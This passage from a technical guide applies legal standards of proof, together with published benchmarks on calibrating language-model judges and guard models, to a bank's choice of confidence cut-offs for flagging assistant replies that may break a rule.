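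Kaplow also argues that a stricter standard can increase the number of wrongful findings. Suppose people perform 10,000 harmless acts and a court wrongly punishes 1% of them, or 100. The court then raises its standard, and the error rate falls to 0.8%. If people now feel safer and perform 15,000 such acts, the court wrongly punishes 120.

The probability of a violation depends on the base rate as well as the strength of the evidence. Suppose a phrase is 20 times as likely to appear in replies that break the bank's rule as in replies that comply. A reply with that phrase has a 95% chance of being a violation if half of all replies break the rule, but a 51% chance if 5% do. A fixed probability threshold therefore requires stronger evidence when violations are rare. The base rate may also change once people respond to enforcement.

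A defender of thresholds based on the harm from errors can accept all this, because Kaplow still weighs good and bad consequences, but counts more than the harm done in the case at hand. Courts rarely know base rates or the size of deterrent effects, which makes his approach hard to apply. The bank can estimate its base rate from labelled replies. The prospect of a flag doesn't change how its assistant behaves, but if the bank retrains the assistant on flagged replies, wrong flags could teach it to refuse harmless questions about funds, which resembles the chilling effect that Kaplow describes.

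### The proof paradoxes

Some philosophers and lawyers doubt that standards of proof are about probability alone. Ross's (2024) introduction to the philosophy of legal proof treats this as one of its five main questions. Two well-known hypothetical cases illustrate this doubt.

In the gatecrasher case, 1,000 people watch a rodeo but only 499 paid, and nobody kept tickets. The organizer sues one spectator, with no evidence except these numbers. There is a 50.1% probability that this person didn't pay, so it is more likely than not that they didn't. In the blue bus case, an unidentified bus injures someone in a town where one company runs 80% of the buses. Most people think neither the spectator nor the bus company should lose on such evidence, yet they might accept an eyewitness who is right 80% of the time.

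One reply is that the true probabilities are lower than they look, because an injured person who offers only market shares may have failed to look for better evidence or may have found it unhelpful. This works for some real lawsuits but not for the imaginary cases, which stipulate that no other evidence exists. Another reply is that a high probability is not enough, and the evidence must also depend on what the particular defendant did. The attendance figures would be the same whether or not a given spectator had paid. An eyewitness report would probably have been different if another company's bus had caused the accident. A third argument is that if the organizer can win against any spectator, buying a ticket gives no protection from being sued, so spectators have less reason to pay.

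Compliance judges can produce the same kind of evidence. Suppose 60% of replies about the share fund break the rule, and the judge gives every reply about the fund a 0.6 probability of breaking it because of the topic. These scores are perfectly calibrated. If missing a violation is nine times as bad as a false flag and the bank has no option to refer replies, it should flag all of them. That seems reasonable if a flag only delays a message. It seems much less reasonable to discipline an employee for approving one of these replies, since the score doesn't depend on anything the reply said beyond its topic. The bank could test for this problem by editing a reply so that it plainly complies and checking whether the score falls.

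### Claims with several elements

In the bank example, the reply violates the rule only if it is a personal recommendation and the bank has not obtained the necessary information. Suppose these two elements are independent and each has a probability of 0.7. A civil court that checks each element against a preponderance standard would find a violation, although the probability that both are true is 0.49. Lawyers call this the conjunction problem, and it gets worse with more elements. Five independent elements at 0.7 have a joint probability of 0.17.

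*Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof* (Cheng, 2013) argues that preponderance is a ratio between probabilities, not a fixed threshold of 0.5. On this view, the court compares the claimant's account with each rival account separately. Suppose a violation has two elements, and the probability that both are true is 0.49. The two accounts in which only one element is true have probabilities of 0.21 each, and the account in which neither is true has 0.09. The claimant wins because the violation is more likely than any rival account, even though its probability is below 0.5.

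This may describe civil trials well, but it does not minimize the bank's costs. A flag is wrong if any rival account is true, and the rival accounts have a combined probability of 0.51. The bank needs the probability of the whole violation. Multiplying the judge's probabilities for the separate elements gives this only if those probabilities are calibrated and the elements are independent. If the two elements always occurred together, the joint probability would be 0.7.

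### Applying legal standards to automated enforcement

The legal scholar evelyn douek applied the argument about error to online platforms in *Governing Online Speech* (2021). She argued that enforcing speech rules at their scale is always a matter of probability, so platforms must decide what error rates are reasonable and which kinds of error they prefer.

Harlan's reasoning about the harm from each kind of error applies directly, but the standard it supports depends on the consequence of the finding. The bank might hold back a reply when the probability of a violation is above 0.1, because a delay does little harm. For a decision to suspend the employee who approved the reply, a wrong finding could do ten times as much harm as a missed violation, which would put the threshold at 0.91. The same language-model judge can serve both purposes if it reports a probability and the bank applies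 a separate threshold to each decision.

A burden of proof also determines who loses when the evidence is incomplete. If part of the conversation is missing, the bank may want to hold the reply but take no action against the employee. The bank should set this rule in advance. Otherwise the outcome will depend on whether the model labels an incomplete record "violation" or "compliant", which may vary from case to case.

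The argument in *Addington* about later correction also applies here. If appeals promptly reverse 80% of wrongful suspensions, fully undo their effects and leave correct suspensions in place, the expected harm of a wrongful suspension falls from 10 to 2, and the threshold falls from 0.91 to 0.67. Appeals correct fewer missed violations, because the employee has no reason to challenge a verdict of "compliant" and the customer may never learn that the reply broke a rule.

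The survey percentages are less applicable to the bank. They describe how people interpret legal phrases, in proceedings where both sides can present evidence and the court can seldom check its verdict. They don't measure the bank's own costs or show whether its judge is right 90% of the time when it reports 0.9, which the bank can check against labelled replies.

Courts also apply these standards mainly to disputes about what happened. The dispute at the bank is about whether the assistant's reply counts as a recommendation, not about what it wrote. *Addington* is the closest of these cases because the Supreme Court recognized that uncertainty about interpretation can make a very high standard impossible to meet. If compliance officers split six to four on a reply after reading the whole conversation, a judge that predicts their opinions accurately will give it a probability of about 0.6.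 A threshold of 0.91 would then rule out any suspension over that reply, however good the judge became, so the bank would need a clearer rule to punish such cases.

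## Benchmark comparisons of the ways a judge can express confidence

The bank's cut-offs are only as good as the probability its judge reports. Besides token probability, verbalized confidence and sampling agreement, the bank could use a probe, a small statistical model that uses the judge's activations (the numbers the judge computes internally as it reads and writes) to predict whether a verdict is correct.

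| Signal | How the bank gets it | Cost, relative to a bare verdict | Works through a closed API? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Read the probabilities of the verdict words | 1× | Only if the provider returns them |
| Verbalized confidence | Ask for a percentage | 1.7× | Yes |
| Sampling agreement | Run the judge several times and count the verdicts | 4× for four runs | Yes |
| Probe | Train a small model on the activations | One run, plus training on labelled verdicts | No |

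The multiples come from token counts for one model, Qwen3-32B, on ordinary classification tasks, reported in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026).

A closed API lets customers send text to a model without giving them access to its internals. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) listed what such APIs returned up to March 2026. Anthropic's Claude models had never returned token probabilities, and Google's Gemini stopped returning them with version 3.0 Pro. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned them only in some configurations, for at most five candidate tokens.

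### Flagging unsafe content

In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) ran the comparison closest to rule compliance. Six open general-purpose models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, decided whether to flag about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, from seven safety benchmarks. All the models were overconfident, but verbalized confidence had a lower ECE than token probability for every model (0.04 to 0.19, against 0.13 to 0.37).

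Token probability was better at ranking verdicts. When Hu set aside the least confident verdicts, as if for human review, fewer errors remained if confidence was measured by token probability. Sampling agreement did worse. A bank without labelled cases might therefore prefer the verbalized figure, while one that can rescale its scores has reason to prefer token probability.

The models received one standard instruction, although the benchmarks define unsafe content differently, so this tests a general sense of harm more than the ability to interpret a particular rule. A low ECE also did not mean that a model moderated well. OLMo-2-7B had almost the lowest ECE for token probability, 0.127, but missed 54% of the harmful items.

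### A probe trained on answer pairs

*Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues at Meta, 2025) tested probes on eight judges: Llama 8B, Llama 70B and Qwen 32B; a version of each fine-tuned for judging (the J1 family); and Llama Scout and GPT-OSS-20B. Each judge read two answers to the same question, reasoned in writing and picked the better one. This task differs from judging rule compliance, because one answer can be better than the other even when both break a rule or neither does.

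The probe takes the activations from a middle layer at the last token, multiplies each by a learned weight and adds them up to get a confidence between 0 and 1. Radharapu and colleagues chose the weights that minimized the Brier score on 4,000 verdicts known to be right or wrong. The verdicts came from the PPE benchmark. Half were about which answer people preferred, and the other half were about correctness in mathematics, coding, science, general knowledge and instruction following.

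The evaluation compared the probe with verbalized confidence and with agreement across ten runs. It used the rest of PPE and two benchmarks that were not in the probe's training data, JudgeBench (620 pairs) and RewardBench (about 3,000).

Alongside the ECE they report the Kuiper statistic, which doesn't need groups. It sorts the verdicts by confidence $S_j$ and keeps a running total of how far the outcomes $R_j$ (1 if correct, 0 if not) depart from it:

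$$C_k=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k}(R_j-S_j)\,S_j,\qquad \text{Kuiper}=\max_k C_k-\min_k C_k$$

The total starts at zero, and a long run of overconfident verdicts drives it down. The extra factor $S_j$ gives confident verdicts more weight. The table below averages the published results over six judges, leaving out Llama Scout and GPT-OSS-20B. Each cell gives the Kuiper statistic followed by the ECE, and lower is better for both.

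| | PPE correctness | PPE preference | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 0.14 / 0.13 | 0.17 / 0.16 | 0.17 / 0.16 | 0.03 / 0.04 |
| Agreement with the majority of ten runs | 0.17 / 0.17 | 0.17 / 0.17 | 0.17 / 0.19 | 0.07 / 0.08 |
| Probe | 0.03 / 0.04 | 0.05 / 0.07 | 0.07 / 0.09 | 0.11 / 0.13 |

On the instruction-following part of PPE, which is the closest to rule compliance, the probe's ECE for these six judges was 0.02 to 0.07, compared with 0.07 to 0.22 for verbalized confidence. The probe also did well for Llama Scout, one of the other two judges. For the other, GPT-OSS-20B, its results on JudgeBench were mixed, with a better Kuiper statistic than ten-run agreement but a worse ECE.

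On RewardBench the order reverses, and verbalized confidence looks best. The six judges were right about 88% of the time there, against 66% on JudgeBench. A judge that wrote "90%" after every verdict would therefore have an ECE of 0.02 on RewardBench and 0.24 on JudgeBench. The fine-tuned Llama 8B judge came close to doing this. Its accuracy fell from 84% on RewardBench to 55% on JudgeBench while its ECE rose from 0.007 to 0.263, so its average stated confidence can hardly have changed, and it looked well calibrated on RewardBench because its accuracy there was high.

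The probe was underconfident on RewardBench. Radharapu and colleagues consider this desirable in fields such as medicine and law. It may simply result from the training data. The probe learned from verdicts that were right about two-thirds of the time, so it would tend to score too low wherever the judge is much more accurate than that.

The comparison in the table is also uneven, because the probe learned from 4,000 labels while the verbalized and sampling scores used none. On JudgeBench, the probe's AUROC for telling correct from incorrect verdicts was only 0.002 to 0.056 higher than that of verbalized confidence across the six judges. Most of the probe's advantage therefore came from how closely its level of confidence matched its accuracy. The bank could probably also correct the level of verbalized confidence by rescaling it with the same labels.

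### Accurate guard models with unreliable confidence

*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan et al., 2026) compared 13 guard models on public safety datasets. Qwen3Guard 8B was the best at ranking unsafe text above safe text, with an average area under the precision-recall curve of 0.94 out of 1, but its expected calibration error (ECE) averaged 0.138. LLaDA-Guard, which Lek and colleagues built, ranked almost as well, at 0.93, and had the lowest average ECE, 0.088. It also made substantially fewer errors at above 90% confidence than Qwen3Guard. Such errors matter most to a bank that refers only doubtful cases for review, because nobody checks the confident judgments.

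Most guard models read the text and predict a verdict word. LLaDA-Guard instead hides parts of the text and measures how well it can reconstruct them, once under the label "safe" and once under "unsafe". If unsafe and safe texts are equally common, the difference between the two log-likelihoods gives the log-odds that the text is unsafe.

ECE varied a lot between datasets, which the averages don't show. LLaDA-Guard had the lowest ECE on only one of the seven datasets. Another guard model, WildGuard, had an ECE of 0.02 on one dataset and 0.24 on a set of harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito. Liu and colleagues had already found overconfidence in nine guard models in 2024. Still, on the datasets where training overlap was not a known problem, the four guard models that Hu tested were better calibrated than the general-purpose models, with an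 average ECE of 0.13 against 0.205.

### Why the comparisons conflict

Studies disagree about which signal is best partly because an answer's token probability depends on the text before it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested this with five open models on four sets of short questions. They kept each answer, its verbalized confidence and its correctness label fixed, and measured the answer's token probability after different prompts.

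Token probability hardly separated right answers from wrong ones when it was measured after the bare question (average AUROC 0.57), but it did better when measured after the prompt that had produced the answer (0.76). Verbalized confidence fell between the two, with an average AUROC of 0.70. The average token score also rose from 0.15 after the bare question to 0.73 after the original prompt, so a threshold chosen under one prompt is useless under the other.

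A compliance verdict is more like a multiple-choice answer than a free-form one, and the effect was smaller in multiple-choice format. The AUROC gap between the two signals changed by 0.04 on average and never changed sign, but for one model the gap in ECE changed by as much as 0.34. The bank should fit any threshold or correction with the exact prompt it will use.

The model's generation may also matter. Hsiao compared confidence signals from models judging summaries. On criteria that people disagree about, verbalized confidence held up better than a token-based score for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, while the opposite was true for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The test measured correlation with human ratings, not calibration. The two methods also used different prompts, and Kim and Kang's results suggest that this could have affected the comparison.

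Hsiao also improved the verbalized figures by changing the prompt. On tasks that ask whether a text is faithful to its source, warning the judge that it had been overconfident in the past cut calibration error by about four percentage points. Asking the judge to argue both sides before deciding barely changed calibration. With both additions, the models Hsiao groups as pre-2025 lost 1.8 points of balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity), while newer ones gained 0.7. The warning would presumably worsen calibration if the judge were not already overconfident.

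A model's stated confidence and its token probabilities also won't necessarily agree. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) altered activations inside Google's Gemma 3 27B as it rated its own answers to trivia questions. They found that the model assesses an answer just after writing it, then draws on that assessment when asked how confident it is. The assessment predicted much of the variation in stated confidence that token probabilities did not.

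### Verbalized numbers bunch together

Merdjanovska and colleagues prompted Qwen3-32B to label film-review sentences as positive or negative and to state its confidence. The model used only eight different confidence values across the whole dataset, and gave exactly 95% for more than half of its answers. One confidence threshold rejected 23.6% of the answers and gave 97.9% accuracy on the rest. The next available threshold raised accuracy to 98.7% but rejected 39.7% of the answers.

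A "compliant" verdict at 95% confidence implies a 0.05 chance of a violation, which is above the bank's cut-off of 0.033 for passing a reply. If half the judge's verdicts were "compliant" at 95%, the bank would refer all of those replies, but it would pass them all if it raised the cut-off slightly, to just above 0.05.

The fix that Merdjanovska and colleagues propose reads the probability of each digit instead of taking the written number at face value. With $P_1(d)$ and $P_2(d)$ for the probabilities of digit $d$ in the tens and units places:

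$$\text{confidence}=\sum_{d=0}^{9}10d\,P_1(d)+\sum_{d=0}^{9}d\,P_2(d)$$

Suppose the judge writes "95", but its probabilities for the first digit were 0.7 for 9, 0.2 for 8 and 0.1 for 7, and for the second 0.8 for 5 and 0.2 for 0. The tens contribute 86 and the units 4, so the confidence becomes 90%. This approximation treats the two digits as independent. In the film-review test, the method gave hundreds of distinct values, and the user could now reach 98% accuracy by rejecting 28.1% of answers. The average ECE over four datasets hardly changed, falling from 0.235 to 0.234. The method also needs token probabilities, so it doesn't help with the closed models for which verbalized confidence is most useful.

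Bunched confidence scores also distort comparisons between methods. A common summary measure averages accuracy over all rejection rates, but with four runs, sampling agreement takes only a few values, so most rejection rates can't be achieved. Sampling agreement ranked first of five methods when the achievable points were joined by straight lines, and last when they were joined by steps, which Merdjanovska and colleagues argue is correct.

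### Rescaling the scores

The bank can use labelled cases to correct a judge's probabilities without changing the judge. The overconfident judge from earlier gave a probability of 0.02 to 100 replies, 20 of which broke the rule, and 0.95 to another 100, 60 of which broke it. The corrections work on the log-odds of each probability $p$, $s=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which are −3.89 and 2.94 here.

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a single number $T$ and converts the result back into a probability. The bank chooses the $T$ that makes the labelled outcomes most likely, which for these 200 replies is about 3.8:

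$$\frac{1}{1+e^{3.89/3.8}}\approx 0.26,\qquad \frac{1}{1+e^{-2.94/3.8}}\approx 0.68$$

Both scores now fall between the cut-offs of 0.033 and 0.7, so the bank refers all 200 replies at a total cost of 60, compared with 220 when it trusted the raw scores.

The corrected scores are still too high, because the true shares are 0.20 and 0.60. Dividing by $T$ pulls every score towards one half but cannot lower them all. Platt scaling adds a shift, replacing $s$ with $as+b$. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that temperature scaling is the special case with no shift. With $a=0.262$ and $b=-0.366$, the two scores become 0.20 and 0.60.

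Neither method changes the order of the scores as long as $a$ is positive. Temperature scaling also leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged, so verdicts at a threshold of 0.5 stay the same, though decisions at the bank's cut-offs can change, as they do here. The Platt correction above, by contrast, moves a raw score of 0.80 to 0.5.

Hu fitted one temperature per model on half the Safety-Flag items, about 700 labelled cases, and tested it on the rest. The best temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, and the ECE for token probability fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that temperature scaling also reduced the ECE of guard models, and that training them to give the same score to paraphrases of a text reduced it about as much.

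Contextual calibration needs no labels. As *UniGuard* (2026) describes it for guard models, the user submits an input with no content, such as "N/A", and treats any lean in the answer as bias. Suppose the judge gives "N/A" a 0.7 probability of violation. Dividing a real reply's probabilities by those for "N/A" and renormalizing turns a score of 0.80 into

$$\frac{0.80/0.70}{0.80/0.70+0.20/0.30}\approx 0.63$$

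This method can remove a general preference for one verdict, but not overconfidence in both. It also works poorly for some rules. Under a rule against recommending investments, for example, a judge is right to call the reply "N/A" compliant, and correcting for that preference would produce false flags. Radharapu and colleagues add that the method works on a single output token, so it doesn't apply to judges that write out their reasoning.

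Another way to avoid labels is to calibrate against the model's agreement with itself. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) draw two answers to each question and record only whether they match. They then use isotonic regression to fit a step function that never falls as the original score rises. After fitting, the model needs only one run per question. This improved calibration on mathematics and general questions, but the method's guarantee covers agreement rather than correctness. If a model consistently misread a rule, its judgments would still receive confidence scores close to 1.

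### What a fixed benchmark leaves out

A benchmark fixes the prompt, the definition of a violation and the mix of cases, but a user may change all three. When Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", the main type of error switched between over-flagging and under-flagging in four of twelve combinations of model and dataset.

The mix of cases matters at least as much. Half of Hu's items were harmful. Llama-3.1-8B judged 54% of all items correctly, and its token probabilities had an ECE of 0.37. It flagged 85% of the harmless items, with high confidence. If only 5% of items were harmful and the model performed the same on each type, its accuracy would drop to 19% and its ECE would rise to about 0.7. Fitting a temperature on the benchmark would not solve this, because the rescaled probabilities would still be based on a mix in which half the items are harmful.

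## Experiments with graded compliance scores and cut-offs

A yes-or-no verdict doesn't distinguish a hint that many savers choose the share fund from an instruction to put everything into it. The bank could instead ask its judge for a graded score, say from 1 (clearly complies) to 10 (clearly breaks the rule), and decide afterwards which scores count as violations. It could then be stricter or more lenient by changing the cut-off instead of the prompt.

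### The most likely score and the expected score

When the judge writes its score, it gives a probability to every number on the scale, just as it does to the words of a verdict. The usual practice is to keep only the most likely score, or mode. The alternative is the expected score, or mean, which weights each score $k$ by its probability $P(k)$ after rescaling the probabilities to add up to one:

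$$\text{expected score}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}k\,P(k)$$

Two replies can have the same mode and quite different means:

| | P(2) | P(3) | P(4) | P(8) | Most likely score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0 | 3 | 2.9 |
| Reply B | 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 3 | 4.7 |

The judge assigns a 30% probability to a score of 8 for reply B, and reporting only the mode discards this information. *TrustJudge* (2025) attributes much of the inconsistency in judges' scores to this loss.

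As with verdict words, rescaling can hide a refusal to answer. *Is Your Neighborhood Safe?* (2026), which asks models to rate the safety of urban areas, therefore records the total probability the model gave to numbers. If the judge puts 95% on a reply such as "I can't tell", its expected score is based on only the other 5%, and the bank would do better to count the case as an abstention. If a closed model doesn't provide token probabilities, the bank can estimate the expected score by averaging the scores from several runs.

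### Does the mean work better?

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the mean and the mode of a judge's score distribution on pairs of answers where people had chosen the better one. The pairs came from RewardBench (2,985 pairs on chat, safety and reasoning) and MT-Bench (1,132 pairs on which the human judges were unanimous). Four language models scored each answer alone, scored both together, or named the better one, with and without written reasoning. The mean was more accurate than the mode in 92 of 120 combinations of model, method and dataset.

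The table shows accuracy in percent when the judges scored each answer separately on a scale from 1 to 9, without written reasoning. Each cell gives the accuracy using the mode, then the accuracy using the mean. A tie earns half a point.

| Judge | RewardBench | Its safety part | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0 / 88.0 | 88.5 / 89.7 | 80.5 / 83.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2 / 79.3 | 78.2 / 80.8 | 71.9 / 81.5 |
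| Mistral-7B | 62.7 / 72.1 | 75.7 / 79.6 | 66.2 / 74.0 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 66.0 / 75.2 | 73.4 / 76.6 | 73.5 / 81.6 |

Ties explain nearly all of the difference. GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of the RewardBench pairs, and Llama's tied on 35%. On the tied pairs, the mean score was still higher for the better answer about 70% of the time. The two methods were almost equally accurate on the other pairs.

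Written reasoning narrowed the score distributions, for reasons discussed in the next section. With scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores on RewardBench was 0.10 without reasoning and 0.04 with it. Taking the mean of a narrower distribution has less benefit. On the safety pairs with reasoning, using the mean gained one point for GPT-4o, lost three for Llama and made almost no difference for the other two models.

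Wang and colleagues also tried cautious scores. One subtracts from each answer's mean score a measure of how far its scores spread below that mean. This raised accuracy on RewardBench from 88.0% to 88.4% for GPT-4o and from 79.3% to 79.9% for Llama. Another uses the score at the first percentile, so even a small chance of a very low score counts against an answer. It clearly beat the median for Llama on MT-Bench (79.2% against 73.9%) but not for GPT-4o on RewardBench.

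At the bank, higher scores are worse, so a cautious score would add the upward spread. Reply A would rise from 2.9 to 3.4 and reply B from 4.7 to 6.5. But the bank's cut-offs already account for how serious a missed violation is, and a cautious score might count that twice.

All of these are preference tasks, and the four judges date from 2024. A compliance judge compares one reply with a cut-off, so a tie between two replies matters only if one is more likely to break the rule. The mean would still give the bank many more possible cut-offs than ten whole numbers do. Nobody seems to have published the same comparison for rule compliance. The closest deployed example, OpenAI's test of whether its models follow their behavior specification, uses neither. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), GPT-5 Thinking scores each answer five times from 1 to 7, and a median of 6 or 7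 counts as compliant. This amounts to a majority vote, so scores of 6, 6, 6, 2 and 2 pass even though their mean is 4.4.

### Why 7 out of 10 is not a 70% chance

A score usually measures how bad a reply is rather than the probability that it breaks the rule. A judge may give a 7 because it is certain of a moderately serious breach or because it suspects a grave one. The steps on the scale may also be unequal, so the chance of a violation may change far more between 6 and 7 than between 2 and 3.

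Some studies set the cut-off by convention. *VoirDire* (2026) has models rate the toxicity of comments from 0 to 9 and counts anything above the midpoint, 4.5, as toxic. Whether the midpoint is a sensible cut-off depends on how each model uses the scale.

Labelled cases can supply the missing link. Imagine that the bank's compliance officers have labelled 500 replies, 63 of them violations:

| Score | Replies | Violations | Observed share | Isotonic fit | Logistic fit |
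|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 240 | 1 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| 3–4 | 100 | 7 | 0.070 | 0.063 | 0.026 |
| 5–6 | 60 | 3 | 0.050 | 0.063 | 0.112 |
| 7–8 | 60 | 18 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.377 |
| 9–10 | 40 | 34 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.744 |

The shares for 3–4 and 5–6 are in the wrong order, so isotonic regression, which never lets the probability fall as the score rises, pools them into 10 violations among 160 replies. A logistic fit draws a smooth S-shaped curve through the data. With $s$ as the midpoint of each band, the best fit here is

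$$P(\text{violation})=\frac{1}{1+e^{6.385-0.784s}}$$

Under either method, a score of 7 means a chance of roughly 0.3.

With the bank's cut-offs of 0.033 and 0.7, replies scored 3 or 4 go to a person under the isotonic fit but pass under the logistic fit. Referring these 100 replies costs 30 and passing them costs 63, which favours the isotonic fit. But the seven violations among them are compatible with a true violation rate of about 3% to 14%, and at 3% passing would cost slightly less than referral.

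Published advice tends to favour the logistic fit when labels are scarce. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found it the most robust default for combined scores from several judges, while isotonic regression overfitted when those scores took few distinct values. In *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025), logistic-type corrections fitted on 20 to 320 human labels beat the raw ratings on calibration error and accuracy.

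No such map can improve the order of the scores. In *Quantiles, Not Points*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) fitted 17 kinds of map from judges' scores to human ratings of answer quality and tested them on held-out cases. Fourteen significantly reduced the error, but the median rank correlation with the human ratings stayed at 0.494.

A map can also remove distinctions between scores. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used 300 expert-panel scores to correct three judges that were stricter than the experts, including on patient safety. The isotonic maps raised the judges' scores, but the maximum was still 5, so the corrected scores covered a narrower range. Each judge had its own map, sensibly, because judges differ in strictness. For example, in *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026), one of five judges scored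 higher on average than the others on every criterion.

Subasic and colleagues prefer quantile matching, which gives the judge's scores the same overall distribution as the human scores. With yes-or-no labels, it would flag as many replies as there are violations, here the 63 with the highest scores. The method ignores how harmful each kind of error is, so it is better suited to a bank that wants to estimate how common violations are than to one that has to decide about each reply.

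### Choosing a cut-off on one set and testing it on another

The bank can also skip the probabilities and try each cut-off on its labelled replies. If referral isn't available, flagging scores of 7 and above gives the lowest weighted error of the cut-offs between bands. The total is 147, from 48 wrong flags with a weight of 1 each and 11 missed violations with a weight of 9 each. This figure is probably too low for future replies, because the bank chose the cut-off that did best on these ones. To get a fairer estimate, it needs labelled replies that it didn't use to choose the cut-off. If it has too few labels to set some aside, it can use cross-fitting, as *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) does, and score each part of the data with a map fitted on the other parts.

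The Qwen team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) shows how much choosing a cut-off after seeing the results can raise a score. Qwen3Guard, one of the guard models from the previous section, answers "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe". Its strict mode counts "controversial" as unsafe, and its loose mode counts it as safe. The 8B model's reported average F1 on seven English prompt benchmarks is 90.0, using whichever mode scored better on each benchmark. (F1 is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision, where precision is the share of flags that are correct.) With one mode throughout, the average is 86.2 for strict or 86.3 for loose, slightly below the 87.0 of a rival model, PolyGuard.

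In *FlexGuard*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) separated scoring from applying a cut-off. Their guard model scores the severity of unsafe content from 0 to 100. They tested it on 2,000 prompts and 2,000 responses that annotators had sorted into five tiers, from benign to extreme. A strict policy forbids everything above benign, a moderate one also allows the low tier, and a loose one forbids only the top two tiers. Ding and colleagues either took the cut-offs from the scoring instructions (20, 40 and 60) or chose those with the highest F1 on a separate validation set. Each cell in the table gives F1 on prompts and then on responses.

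| Method | Strict | Moderate | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlexGuard, cut-offs from the instructions | 80.6 / 75.8 | 83.6 / 83.2 | 76.6 / 77.0 |
| FlexGuard, cut-offs from validation data | 84.0 / 75.8 | 83.1 / 82.7 | 78.3 / 82.4 |
| Qwen3Guard, token-probability cut-offs from validation data | 83.0 / 69.2 | 75.2 / 81.2 | 67.1 / 79.5 |
| GPT-5, strictness described in the prompt | 71.0 / 74.1 | 77.6 / 81.3 | 71.3 / 76.9 |

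Validation data improved results most under the loose policy for responses and slightly worsened them under the moderate one. FlexGuard's advantage over Qwen3Guard is consistent with the distinction between severity and probability. A guard model can assign a high probability to the "unsafe" token even when a message is only mildly rude, so raising the cut-off on that probability won't reliably let mild cases through.

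Training on numerical scores helped only when the scores rated severity. When Ding and colleagues trained the same base model on safe and unsafe labels alone, its average F1 on prompts was 64.3. Random scores that agreed with the labels gave about the same result (64.6), while severity scores raised it to 77.9. A language model had assigned the severity scores from written instructions, and they were adjusted to agree with the labels. The benchmark's own labels also began as a language model's suggestions, which people then corrected, so the benchmark may favour a model trained on such scores.

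F1 is a poor guide to the bank's choice. Half the benchmark's cases are unsafe under the strict policy but only a quarter under the loose one, so some of Qwen3Guard's decline in F1 would occur even if it separated safe from unsafe cases equally well under both. Flagging everything gives an F1 of 66.67 under the strict policy and 54.55 under the moderate one. WildGuard, another guard model, gets exactly these scores on responses, so the cut-off chosen for the best F1 seems to flag every response. A cut-off chosen to minimize cost would do this only if missed violations were expensive enough to justify it.

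### What a middle grade means

A reply that scores 5 may be a slight but definite breach, the rule may be unclear about it, or the judge may be uncertain. The bank would want to tolerate or correct a slight breach, rewrite an unclear rule, and send a doubtful reply to a person. Averaging hides which case it is, because a judge that puts all its probability on 5 and one that splits it equally between 1 and 9 both give an expected score of 5.

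Qwen3Guard's "controversial" grade combines all three meanings. The technical report lists it as a level of severity, but defines it as content whose harmfulness may depend on context or that applications' policies may treat differently. The training labels came from disagreement between models. The team trained some models to be strict and others to be lenient, and marked a case "controversial" when the strict and lenient predictions conflicted. A case could get the label because the policy was open to dispute or because it was hard for the models to classify.

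Even the whole distribution of a judge's scores may not show that the judge is uncertain between two readings of a rule, because the distributions that Wang and colleagues measured on the nine-point scale nearly always had a single peak. On MT-Bench, the spread of GPT-4o's scores also correlated only weakly with disagreement among people (rank correlations of 0.19 to 0.27).

Repeated runs can at least reveal an unstable judgment. *InvisibleBench* (2025), a test of AI companions for caregivers, scores safety five times on a scale from 0 to 3 and uses the spread of the scores to find cases for human review. The bank could separate the three meanings by asking individually how likely the reply is to break the rule, how serious the breach would be, and whether the rule clearly covers the case. It would have to check the answers to each question against labels of the same kind.

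### Scale length and wording

A longer scale doesn't necessarily carry more information. When Wang and colleagues replaced the nine-point scale with one from 1 to 99, the accuracy of the mean on RewardBench fell from 88.0% to 86.7% for GPT-4o and stayed at 79.3% for Llama. When GPT-4o reasoned first, it gave a typical multiple of five about 18 times the probability of an adjacent number, so the mode on such a scale is usually one of about twenty round numbers.

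Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had six models and twelve graduate students rate 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, with fractions allowed. They measured agreement between the average human and average model ratings with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when the ratings are identical. Agreement was highest on the 0–5 scale (0.853) and lowest on 0–10 (0.805). For toxicity, the nearest of the six tasks to rule compliance, it was 0.862 on 0–5 and about 0.83 on the other two. Each task had only 25 items, and for open-ended chat answers agreement was highest on 0–10, so the results support at most a mild preference for short scales.

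This kind of agreement also matters less once the bank fits its own map. A judge that scores everything two points too high lowers the intraclass correlation, but the map corrects that error. The best scale for the bank is the one on which scores for violations and compliant replies overlap least, and Li and colleagues did not measure that overlap.

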